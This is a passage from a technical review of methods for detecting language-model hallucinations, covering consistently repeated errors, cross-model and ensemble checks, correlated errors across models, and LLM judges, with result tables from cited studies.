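A resampling check measures how consistently the generator gives the same answer. Suppose a user asks a model for the capitals of Canada and Australia, ten times each, and it always answers Ottawa and Sydney. Both answers get a semantic entropy of zero, the lowest possible, so the check rates them equally safe, although the capital of Australia is Canberra. More samples or a better comparison model wouldn't help distinguish the wrong answer from the right one, because the samples within each set agree equally well.

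Errors like this can make a resampling check do worse than chance. An answer that never varies gets the lowest possible hallucination score, while some correct answers vary and score higher. If 80% of correct answers never vary, a repeated error ties with those and scores lower than the other 20%. Ties count as half, so the AUROC on these errors is 0.40.

### How often models repeat their errors

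In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) defined and counted repeated errors. They graded a model's greedy answer to each question against the reference answer and left out refusals. For each wrong answer, they sampled 15 more answers to the same question at temperature 0.5 and used two-way entailment to test whether all 16 meant the same thing. They classed the error as "self-consistent", or repeated, if all 16 did, and otherwise as varied.

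This definition is strict. If a model gives a wrong answer 95% of the time, there is only a 46% chance that all 15 samples match it. At 99%, the chance is 86%. Many of the errors that Tan and colleagues count as varied may therefore be nearly as stable as the repeated ones.

The study tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four Llama models, with 1 to 70 billion, on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. Within each family, the larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated errors therefore make up a growing share of the mistakes as models improve.

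### What each detector loses

To compare detectors on the two kinds of error, Tan and colleagues built two subsets of each question set for each of four models, one in which all the errors were repeated and one in which they all varied. Both subsets had the same number of errors and the same number of correct answers, so that detectors that need training had equal amounts of data. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, and the last column gives the range over all four models and both question sets.

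| Detector | Varied errors | Repeated errors | Repeated errors, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Generator's verdict on its own answer | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.75–0.86 |

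Semantic entropy was the best of the three untrained methods on varied errors and the worst on repeated ones. Token probabilities also lost most of their usefulness on repeated errors, which makes sense because a model repeats an answer when it gives that answer a high probability. The probability that the generator gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct did somewhat better.

A probe is a small neural network trained on graded examples to recognise the generator's errors from its hidden states, the numbers the generator computes internally as it processes text. The probes kept much of their accuracy, so the hidden states do contain some evidence of repeated errors. But the probes lost more accuracy when Tan and colleagues trained them on one question set and tested them on the other, which is closer to how a developer would use them.

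A detector's overall AUROC therefore depends on the mix of errors. If the correct answers are the same, it is the average of the AUROCs for each kind of error, weighted by each kind's share of the errors. In an invented example, a small model makes 1,000 varied errors and 200 repeated ones, while a larger model makes 300 varied errors and 200 repeated ones. If semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.92 on varied errors and 0.52 on repeated ones, its overall AUROC is 0.85 for the small model and 0.76 for the large one.

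The mix of errors also depends on the questions. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) sorted errors by their apparent cause, using repeated generations and a separate test of what the model knew. They attributed 47.6% of the errors on TriviaQA to wrong knowledge, meaning the model had firmly learned something false. The share was below 10% on their other three question sets, which involved arithmetic, reading a passage or combining clues about scientists. The sorting rules differed between sets, so these percentages are only roughly comparable. The TriviaQA figure fits Tan and colleagues' results. If detection had an AUROC of 0.52 on 47.6% of errors and 0.92 on the rest, the overall AUROC would be 0.73, close to the 0.71 that Tong and colleagues measured for semantic entropy with Llama-3.1-8B.

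### Why a better formula won't help

Xue and colleagues found that the best existing formulas detect hallucinations from the entailment matrix nearly as well as a trained network can. Their network took the whole matrix as input and learned from graded examples, so it could pick up any useful pattern in the ratings, including ones that no formula uses.

A small network trained on limited data only approximates the true ceiling, but the result is what one would expect if repeated errors cause most of the remaining misses. Ten responses of "Sydney" produce the same matrix of all ones as ten responses of "Ottawa", so a detector needs evidence from outside the matrix to tell them apart.

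### Four kinds of error

Token probabilities are another source of evidence, and they don't always miss the same errors as a resampling check. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts errors into four kinds by whether the samples agree and whether the generator gave its tokens a high probability. The four kinds need different detectors.

| | Samples disagree | Samples agree |
|---|---|---|
| High token probability | **Drift:** a different confident error each time. Resampling checks and judges can catch it. | **Entrenched:** the same confident error each time. Only a judge that doesn't share the error can catch it. |
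| Low token probability | **Confabulation:** a different hesitant error each time. All three kinds of detector can catch it. | **Knotted:** the same hesitant error each time. Token probabilities and judges can catch it. |

Repeated errors are the two kinds on the right. A low token probability can expose a knotted error but not an entrenched one.

Chauhan tested six resampling scores, five scores based on token probabilities and four judges on three generators. The test used 500 questions each from TriviaQA, PopQA (which asks about subjects of varying fame), HaluEval (which is meant to provoke hallucinations) and the unanswerable questions in SelfAware. The table shows the AUROC of the best detector of each type.

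| Questions | Generator | Answers graded correct | Resampling | Token probability | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B | 59% | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-4o | 80% | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| PopQA | Llama-3-8B | 38% | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| PopQA | GPT-4o | 70% | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| PopQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
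| HaluEval | Llama-3-8B | 18% | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| HaluEval | GPT-4o | 30% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| HaluEval | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| SelfAware | Llama-3-8B | 7% | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| SelfAware | GPT-4o | 9% | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| SelfAware | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12% | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Chauhan picked the best detectors using the same questions as the table, so the figures slightly overstate the detectors' performance. Most figures have a 95% interval of about ±0.05, so many of the differences within a row are too small to interpret.

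On TriviaQA, the best resampling check's score fell from 0.81 with Llama-3-8B to 0.65 with GPT-4o. Chauhan's explanation is that a larger share of stronger models' errors are entrenched, which would fit Tan and colleagues' counts. But a judge should still catch entrenched errors that it doesn't share, and the best judge's score fell even further, from 0.84 to 0.65.

Grading may explain part of both falls. Chauhan counted a TriviaQA answer as correct only if it contained the wording of the reference answer, ignoring details such as capitals and punctuation, so correct answers that were worded differently counted as errors. These answers make up a larger share of a stronger model's supposed errors, and a good detector loses points for not flagging them. Not every score fell with stronger generators. On PopQA, the best resampling check scored about 0.1 higher with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash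 than with Llama-3-8B.

Chauhan also tested whether the four kinds of error predict which detectors fail, and acknowledges that part of the testing is circular. When a resampling check and a token-probability score disagree about an error, the error must be either drift or knotted, because the same two scores define the categories. Disagreements with a judge are more informative. With Llama-3-8B on PopQA, 72% of the errors on which the resampling check and the judge disagreed were repeated errors, which the judge caught and the resampling check missed. With GPT-4o, 70% were confabulations, so the judge missed the error in most of those disagreements.

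Another test uses labels that come with the questions. Chauhan predicted, for example, that responses about famous subjects would mostly be entrenched and that responses about obscure ones would mostly be confabulations. The most common category matched the prediction in all 12 comparisons, but this support is weaker than it sounds, partly because the test includes correct responses, and correct answers about famous people are naturally confident and consistent. For GPT-4o and Gemini, responses about famous subjects weren't measurably different from those about moderately well-known ones. On the unanswerable questions, the resampling score chosen for those two models gave almost every response the same value, so all of them were classified as "samples agree" whether or not their samples agreed.

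### Questions that have no answer

All three types of detector did worst on the unanswerable questions. Chauhan counted a response to these as correct if it contained a phrase such as "I don't know" or "impossible to say". By that standard, between 88% and 93% of the responses were fabrications. With GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 detectors had an AUROC below 0.5. The AUROC of the generator's verdict on its own answer fell to 0.33, from 0.68 on TriviaQA.

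Chauhan describes a universal blind spot: when a model invents an answer and repeats it with high token probabilities, neither its samples nor its probabilities reveal the error, and a judge lacks the correct answer too. The argument is sound, but it is nearly true by definition, and the experiment only partly supports it. The experiment uses a list of phrases to recognise sensible replies to unanswerable questions, and no such list can cover them all. If a model replied that a question was a matter of taste, but used none of the listed phrases, its reply would count as a fabrication.

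The AUROCs are also based on few correct examples, since only 47 of GPT-4o's 500 responses counted as correct. All 47 were expressions of uncertainty, so an AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tended to rate them as more likely to be hallucinations than definite answers. Kim, Gal and colleagues found the same error when they re-ran other detection methods.

Chauhan then looked for signs of hallucination in Llama-3-8B's hidden states. A probe trained on TriviaQA using the model's last layer did no better than chance on the unanswerable questions (0.43). A probe using layer 8 of 32 reached 0.63, but after correction for testing four layers, the interval was 0.51 to 0.73. Chauhan recommends recognising such questions in advance and either declining them or looking for outside information, so that no detector has to score a made-up answer. A cross-model check might also help, since two models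 that invent answers won't necessarily invent the same one, but Chauhan didn't test this.

### Asking the question differently

Some repeated errors depend on the wording of the question. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) separates these question-level errors from model-level errors, which come from what a particular model has learned. To detect question-level errors, the method rephrases the question in several ways that keep its meaning and compares the generator's answers. To detect model-level errors, it also puts the question to another model. Zhang and colleagues found that comparing repeated answers to a single wording was not enough to detect either kind. Rephrasing reduced the number of persistent errors, possibly because it cleared up ambiguities in the original question.

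Tong and colleagues give an example of how one phrase can mislead a model. They asked whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart was the musician on the Warner Bros. Records label who was not associated with the All-Stars. The answer is Stewart, because Clapton was associated with the All-Stars. The model chose Clapton, possibly because its training text linked him more strongly to the label.

Their detector finds the phrase that most affects the model's preference between two candidate answers, removes it, and measures how the preference responds to the remaining phrases. When the original answer is wrong, removing the misleading phrase often shifts the model towards the right one. On questions about scientists whose facts Llama-3.1-8B had shown it could recall, the detector had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.52 for semantic entropy. It suits this type of error particularly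 well, but on arithmetic problems it scored 0.75, below SelfCheckGPT's 0.79. It also needs training and access to the model's internals.

Changing the order of the options is a simple way to vary a multiple-choice question. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, did this with 48 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. GPT-4.1 favoured the same answer in every order on only 56% of them, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini on 35%. Some of the agreement among samples therefore came from an option's position rather than its content.

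However, many errors persist after rewording. Ding's main data came from 53 graduate students who wrote their own prompts for overlapping sets of questions. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tried the question, meaning that at least 80% of its 50 samples agreed and at most 30% were correct. A few of these questions may have faulty reference answers.

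Another way to check a model's answer is to ask it about the opposite claim. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested models on pairs of statements of which exactly one was true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If a model accepts both, it has made a mistake, and we can tell without a reference answer. But this check can't catch a firmly held false belief, because a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one is still consistent.

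### Comparing answers with a second model's

When a model repeats a wrong answer, a second model can provide evidence of the error. Xue and colleagues sample ten answers from the generator and ten from a second model, all at temperature 1. An NLI model rates how strongly each of the generator's answers entails each of the second model's, giving a 10 × 10 matrix. The cross-model score is 1 minus the average entry. If all ten of the generator's answers are "Sydney", and the second model's are "Canberra" nine times and "Sydney" once, 10 of the 100 entries are 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 0.90. If the second model were always right, the average entry would be the share of the generator's samples that were correct.

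This score can be combined with the mean pairwise distance among the generator's own samples. Suppose the generator's answers to another question split 7–2–1, with the right answer in the majority, and the second model gives the right answer every time. Using only the generator's samples, this question scores 0.46 and looks more suspect than the unanimous "Sydney", which scores 0. The cross-model scores are 0.30 for this question and 0.90 for "Sydney". An equal-weight average gives 0.38 and 0.45, so "Sydney" correctly ranks as more suspect.

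Xue and colleagues trained their network again with both matrices, and its performance clearly improved, in some cases even when the second model was weaker than the generator. A weighted average like the one above came close to this new ceiling. The drawback is the cost. Adding a 70-billion-parameter model to check a 7-billion-parameter generator takes about ten times as much extra computation as the original resampling check. They therefore proposed a procedure that consults the second model on only some questions:

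1. Draw ten samples from the generator and compute their mean pairwise distance.
2. If the distance is below a lower threshold, t₁, accept the answer.
3. If it is above an upper threshold, t*, flag the answer.
4. If it lies between the two, draw ten samples from the second model, compute the cross-model score, and flag the answer unless the score is below a third threshold, t₂.

The developer decides what share of questions to send to the second model, and once t₁ is chosen, this share determines t*. Xue and colleagues selected the thresholds on 400 graded questions and tested them on 400 others. With Llama-3-70B as the second model, the largest gain in AUROC was between 0.07 and 0.10, depending on the question set. Reaching 70% of that gain required sending 40% to 49% of the questions to the second model. Reaching 95% required sending 72% to 87%, a modest saving over sending them all.

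The procedure is poor at catching repeated errors because their mean pairwise distance is close to zero. Unless t₁ is also close to zero, step 2 accepts them without calling the second model. This may be one reason why most of the gain required so many calls. A developer who worries mainly about repeated errors would do better to send the second model the answers on which the samples agree, but where most responses are correct, that will be most of the answers.

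Tan and colleagues found a way to use a second model with less compute if its hidden states are available. The second model reads the question and the generator's answer once, without generating text, and a probe scores the answer from the second model's hidden states. The final score is a weighted average of this score and one from a probe on the generator. On repeated errors by Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, adding the second probe raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.85, or from 0.74 to 0.80 when the probes were trained on the other question set.

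For repeated errors by Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, the generator's own probe scored 0.825. Adding Qwen2.5-3B as a second model raised this to 0.836, and adding Llama-3.2-3B raised it to 0.845. Larger models helped more, with 0.869 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.879 for Llama-3.1-70B. At both sizes, the Llama model, from a different family than the generator, did slightly better. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best weighting gave the generator's probe no weight, so this approach can also work when the generator's hidden states are unavailable.

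### Groups of models

The same idea extends to more than two models. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (Till, Smeaton and colleagues, 2025) divides about 40 samples equally among a group of models and computes the semantic entropy of the pooled answers. The most common answer becomes the group's answer. Suppose three models give 13 samples each. If one always says "Sydney" and the other two always say "Canberra", the group answers "Canberra" with an entropy of 0.64 nats. If two say "Sydney", the group is wrong, but the entropy is still 0.64 and shows that the models disagree. If all three say "Sydney", the entropy falls to zero and gives no sign of the error.

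Till and colleagues formed groups from 15 models with 6 to 141 billion parameters and tested them on 11 sets of questions, most of them multiple-choice. For 586 groups of strong, similarly capable models, they compared the group's AUROC with each member's AUROC when that member supplied all the samples. The group beat its best member in 92% of cases, though by only 1.8% on average. It beat the median member by 5.6%. A group is therefore most useful to a developer who doesn't know in advance which model will do best. It can also be cheaper than sampling only the most expensive member.

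Groups did less well when Till and colleagues required their members to be similar in ability but not necessarily strong, with 68% of groups beating their best member on AUROC. Weak models often disagreed with correct answers, which raised the entropy and would have caused false alarms. The opposite problem arises with specialised questions, where one model may know the answer but be outvoted by several others that share a misconception.

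Stronger models gained more reliably from being grouped with other models. Till and colleagues suggest this is because strong models guess less randomly, so each repeats its own errors more often and can gain more from a different model's answers. This would fit Tan and colleagues' counts, but Till and colleagues didn't test it directly.

### Errors that models share

A second model is useful only if it doesn't make the same mistakes. Tan and colleagues report that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a repeated error, Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6%.

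Other studies find much more overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

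The 60% from Kim, Garg and colleagues is compatible with the 9.6% from Tan and colleagues because the 60% is a share of the questions that both models got wrong, while the 9.6% is a share of one model's repeated errors. Suppose model A gets 100 questions wrong, model B gets 25 of those wrong too, and they give the same wrong answer to 15. Those 15 are 60% of the questions both got wrong but only 15% of the questions A got wrong. Tan and colleagues also required the second model to give the wrong answer in every sample, and their second model was five times the size of the first. Two models that guess are more likely to give the same wrong answer when there are only three wrong options than when they can write anything.

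The share of the generator's errors that a second model would repeat is the more useful figure for choosing that model. A share of 9.6% is encouraging, but it comes from a single pair of models. The share would probably be higher for two models of similar strength, and higher still if they came from the same company.

Choosing a model from a different family helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues measured how often two models both accept the same false statement, for 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. If the models accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate at which both accept one is

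p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

If each model accepts 20% of false statements and the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving each model's error rate to 10% reduces it to 4.2%. The models' accuracy therefore matters more than a moderate change in the correlation.

Both models accepted a false statement about as often in pairs from different families as in pairs from the same family. Two kinds of probe read the models' verdicts from their hidden states. With the first, mixed pairs had an average correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for same-family pairs. Both models accepted 8.9% of false statements in mixed pairs and 9.8% in same-family pairs. With the second probe, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The models were judging statements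 they hadn't written, so these rates don't apply directly to sampled answers.

Adding more models doesn't remove every shared error either. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that 160 of the roughly 12,000 questions in the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro were answered incorrectly by all 37 models. On some of these questions, the models' answers were spread across the wrong options about as evenly as chance would predict, but on others all 37 chose the same wrong option.

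### What is known about models of 2026

Newer models still get some of the same problems wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500 (5.2%, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%). On GPQA Diamond questions without the multiple-choice options, the models Chen tested were all wrong 12.7% of the time.

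Chen also shows that correlations between pairs of models aren't enough to determine how often a whole group will fail together. For example, three models might each get two of four questions wrong. In one case, each pair of models fails on a different question, and no model fails on the fourth. In another, all three models fail on one question, and each fails alone on a different one of the other three. Any two models fail together on exactly one question in both cases, but all three fail together only in the second. On MATH-500, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would be wrong on 2.1% of problems, less than half the actual rate.

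These rates limit what voting can achieve, since a group can't vote for an answer that none of its members gives. They limit detection less, because Chen counts failures whether or not the wrong answers match. When the models all give different wrong answers, a cross-model check would flag them.

Ding's results give some idea of how often wrong answers match, and how reliable a model's agreement with itself is on hard questions. On 77% of the GPQA questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. For GPT-4.1 mini, it was wrong in 36% of such cases. Ding then ran a smaller test on three Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement most often, on 88% of the questions, and was wrong on 36% of those. The less expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on only 20% of the questions where it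 reached that level.

Ding also compared the Claude models' errors with GPT-4.1's on 46 questions. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as many as expected from how often each model picked each letter. GPT-4.1 and Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on 6 of the 12 questions they both got wrong, too few to rule out chance. Some of the shared errors may come from faults in the test, since on at least one question all four models chose the same option and the answer key gave another.

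Most people don't ask chatbots graduate-level science questions with four options, so we can infer little about everyday use from these error rates. None of these studies counts repeated and varied errors separately on open factual questions for a model released in 2026. The evidence that repeated errors persist as models grow still comes from Tan and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, the largest of which has 72 billion parameters.

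## Asking a language model to judge the answer

A judge model that would answer the question correctly can catch a wrong answer even if the generator repeats it in every sample. The developer puts the question and the response into a prompt and turns the judge's verdict into a score. Bouchard and Chauhan limit their judge to three possible replies and instruct it, "DO NOT ANSWER THE QUESTION AGAIN". They leave out the original conversation, so the judge receives only the question and the proposed answer.

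### Three tasks called judging

Researchers use the word "judge" for three tasks that require very different knowledge. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the generator answers "Sydney".

| Task | What the prompt adds | Question to the judge | What the judge must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support checking | Another text, such as a further sample that reads "Canberra is the capital" | Does this text support the answer? | How to read the text |
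| Reference grading | The reference answer, "Canberra" | Does the answer match the reference? | That Sydney and Canberra are different places |
| Judging from memory | Nothing | Is the answer correct? | The capital of Australia |

SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant asks a judge whether a sampled response supports the answer. If the answer and the sample both wrongly give Sydney as Australia's capital, the judge should reply that the sample supports the answer. The error then goes undetected even though the judgment is correct.

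Grading an answer against a reference needs little knowledge of the subject. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, told their judges to accept equivalent wording and not to re-solve the question or dispute the reference. Some cases are still unclear. One judge accepted "the period of Great Depression" where the reference was "1930s", but the benchmark's label counted that answer as wrong. Older judges also made plain mistakes. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, had 11 language models grade answers to 400 TriviaQA questions, and many sometimes misjudged answers that matched the reference word for word.

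Li, Miao and colleagues' results show how much the text added to a judge's prompt can matter. They mainly studied JEV, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. With a reference, JEV agreed with the labels on 94.0% of 150 final answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 96.7%. With supporting evidence instead, JEV agreed with the labels on 87.3% of 3,000 mostly short answers, and Astra on 88.4%. Faulty labels explain much of this lower agreement. After a person had corrected the labels for 240 of these answers, JEV agreed with 95.8% of them and Astra with 98.3%.

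With neither a reference nor evidence, JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 correctly judged only 54% to 56% of 200 longer responses. Half of the responses were hallucinated, so guessing would get 50%. The judges' average confidence was still between 0.91 and 0.96. The responses and labels came from different sources than in the other tests, so the missing evidence may not explain the whole drop in accuracy.

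Judging from memory can work better than that. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked six judges to check 1,621 responses for statements that contradict real-world facts, without giving them source documents. OpenAI's gpt-6-sol had a balanced accuracy of 82%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of correct responses that the judge passes, so guessing gets 50% here too. Most of the responses came from a collection whose errors were deliberately inserted using GPT-4o, and these may be easier or harder to spot than natural errors.

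A judge that searches the web can compare the answer with the pages it finds, so it is doing support checking rather than judging from memory. OpenAI's grading model for ChatGPT traffic works this way. The 96% to 98% on corrected labels roughly indicates how well a judge does when the right evidence is already in the prompt and the answers are short. A judge will do worse if its search finds the wrong page or none.

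### Choosing the judge and what it sees

The easiest method to set up is to have the generator judge its own answers. Tan and colleagues' tests showed that its verdicts carry some information even about repeated errors, but a model that consistently answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia will probably approve "Sydney". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that models tend to rate their own answers as plausible. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them. As with a cross-model check, a judge from another company is safer than one from the generator's own company, if it is at least as accurate. In Bouchard and Chauhan's test on answers by Gemini 1.0 Pro, self-judging had the higher F1 on three question sets and an external judge did on the other three.

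A judge can also see more than one answer. Kadavath and colleagues asked a model for the third president of the United States, listed five sampled answers as "brainstormed ideas" (Thomas Jefferson twice and three other presidents once each), and asked whether "James Monroe" was correct. Such lists improved the judge's verdicts on short answers but helped less with code and multi-step mathematics. They give the judge some of the evidence that a resampling check uses, so if all five samples wrongly named Sydney as the capital of Australia, the judge might well become more confident in that answer.

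Letting the judge reason first helps most when it has to solve a problem. When Li, Miao and colleagues had models pick the better of two answers, GPT-6 Astra, a reasoning model, beat JEV by 28 percentage points on logic puzzles and 14 on mathematics. On short answers with evidence in the prompt, it led by only 1 point. The two models also differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that reasoning adds little when the judge only has to compare two texts. Reasoning also costs more, at about $12 per thousand judgments with GPT-6 Astra compared with 4 cents with JEV.

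### From a verdict to a score

A judge that can only answer "correct", "incorrect" or "unsure" gives a developer just two useful thresholds. Suppose it labels 1,000 responses, 820 as correct, 120 as incorrect and 60 as unsure. The developer can flag only the 120 incorrect responses or all 180 that weren't labeled correct. A reviewer with time to check 50 can't use the labels to choose among the 120.

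P(True) gives a finer score. Kadavath and colleagues show the model the question and a proposed answer, then ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to "(A)" as the next token. If that is 0.7 for "Sydney", the hallucination score is 0.3. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 0.5 for typical answers. Twenty graded examples made it reasonably well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of answers with a P(True) of 0.8 were correct. The examples improved AUROC much less, so they matter more for setting a threshold than for ranking answers.

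P(True) requires token probabilities. If the provider hides them, a developer can instead ask the judge to state its confidence, for example on a six-step scale from 0 to 1. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) tested both methods on four language models judging their own answers to five sets of short-answer questions. P(True) had the higher AUROC in all 20 pairings of model and question set.

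For longer responses, the judge can check each claim separately. *HalluScan* (2026) defines the hallucination score as 1 minus the share of claims that the judge finds supported, so a response with 9 supported claims out of 12 scores 0.25. A response with a single claim can only score 0 or 1, which is equivalent to a yes-or-no judgment.

Scores can cluster near the maximum even when many values are possible. In Liu, Xue and colleagues' study, gpt-6-sol reported a confidence of at least 0.9 for 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors. In Li, Miao and colleagues' main test, JEV gave a confidence of 1 on 2,332 of 4,850 items. It was right on 97.8% of those, but no confidence threshold can separate the errors from the correct verdicts because they all have the same score.

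### Repeatability, false alarms and misses

Judges can be very consistent when the prompt stays the same. Li, Miao and colleagues sent 48 examples to JEV twice more, and none of the 96 verdicts changed. When they reworded the instructions, 4 of the 48 verdicts (8%) changed. No other judge they tested changed more of its verdicts. Individual verdicts can also change while accuracy stays nearly the same. Between two rounds of testing, 7 of JEV's 350 verdicts on hard comparisons changed, but the number of correct verdicts changed by only one.

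The form of the question also affects the judge's output. When Li, Miao and colleagues turned a choice between two labels into a yes-or-no question about one of them, JEV's probabilities shifted by 0.055 on average, and one of the 48 verdicts reversed. A developer who changes the question's form or wording should therefore set the threshold again.

The wording of the prompt can also shift the balance between false alarms and misses, because it defines what counts as an error. A judge told to flag every claim it can't confirm will flag true but obscure claims, while one told to flag only claims it can identify as false will miss invented details about obscure people. Allowing the judge to answer "I am not sure" separates out many of these cases, and the developer then has to decide whether to flag them.

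Two judges can have the same accuracy but make different kinds of error. Liu, Xue and colleagues had judges check responses against source passages; 943 of the responses contained unsupported or contradictory content and 1,732 did not. Perplexity Decider, a decision model, and gpt-6-sol both had a balanced accuracy of 82.7%. The rates in the study imply that Perplexity Decider raised about 55 false alarms and missed about 297 hallucinated responses, while gpt-6-sol raised about 499 false alarms and missed about 56. Both judges received the same criterion, so models can behave very differently when given the same instruction. Liu, Xue and colleagues tried only one prompt per task, so they didn't measure how much a different wording would have changed these figures. A developer can measure this by running two or three wordings on the same graded responses and counting both kinds of error.

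### Panels and second opinions

If three judges each give a wrong verdict on 20% of responses, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on 10.4%. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) uses this kind of argument to show that voting helps when each judge is better than random, and suggests using the same model for every vote. Repeated votes can't help with a judge as consistent as JEV, which would give the same verdict each time.

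Different models make some of the same errors, so a panel of them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Liu, Xue and colleagues combined the three best decision models for each task by majority vote. The vote improved balanced accuracy by about one point on factual contradictions and on fabricated facts. On the other three tasks it did worse than the best single model, which two weaker models can outvote.

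A cascade uses a second judge only when the first has low confidence in its verdict. On factual contradictions, Liu, Xue and colleagues used the strongest decision model's verdicts for most responses and passed the responses with its least confident verdicts to the next model. Balanced accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.2%, about the same as gpt-6-sol, at no more than 3.3% of its cost. They chose the share of responses to pass on using the test responses, but choosing it on separate responses lowered balanced accuracy by at most about half a percentage point.

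Li, Miao and colleagues instead used a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, as the second judge. On the 3,000 short answers with evidence, the 17% of cases where JEV's confidence was below 0.9 went to GPT-6 Astra. Together, the two judges reached 99.8% of GPT-6 Astra's accuracy at 20% of its cost. A cascade can't correct errors that the first judge makes confidently. On the longer responses without evidence, JEV's confidence was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong, so no threshold would have helped.

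### Judges compared with resampling checks

The judges did badly in Bouchard and Chauhan's tests, which used 1,000 questions from each set. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro answered 70% of the questions correctly. Of the answers the best judge accepted, 71% were correct, so its verdicts carried almost no information. Its F1 for correct answers was 0.60, compared with 0.89 for semantic entropy and 0.82 for accepting every answer. Both judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, date from 2023, and the prompt did not let them work through the arithmetic.

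The gap was similar but smaller for a later model, Llama-3.1-8B. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) reports that the model's verdicts on its own answers had an average macro-F1 of 61% over four question sets, compared with 70% for SelfCheckGPT with 15 samples. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and wrong answers. On the multiple-choice set MMLU, the two methods scored nearly the same.

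Chauhan and colleagues' study of newer models shows that the ranking depends on the questions. The table gives AUROCs for two of their question sets, SimpleQA (hard factual questions) and BigMath. The resampling column shows the best of several scores that compare ten samples without using token probabilities. The last column shows the best trained combination of all the scores, including P(True), stated confidence and token probabilities.

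| Questions | Generator | Answers correct | P(True) | Best resampling score | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| SimpleQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 27% | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o mini | 8% | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| BigMath | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| BigMath | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
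| BigMath | GPT-4o | 40% | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| BigMath | GPT-4o mini | 45% | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.88 |

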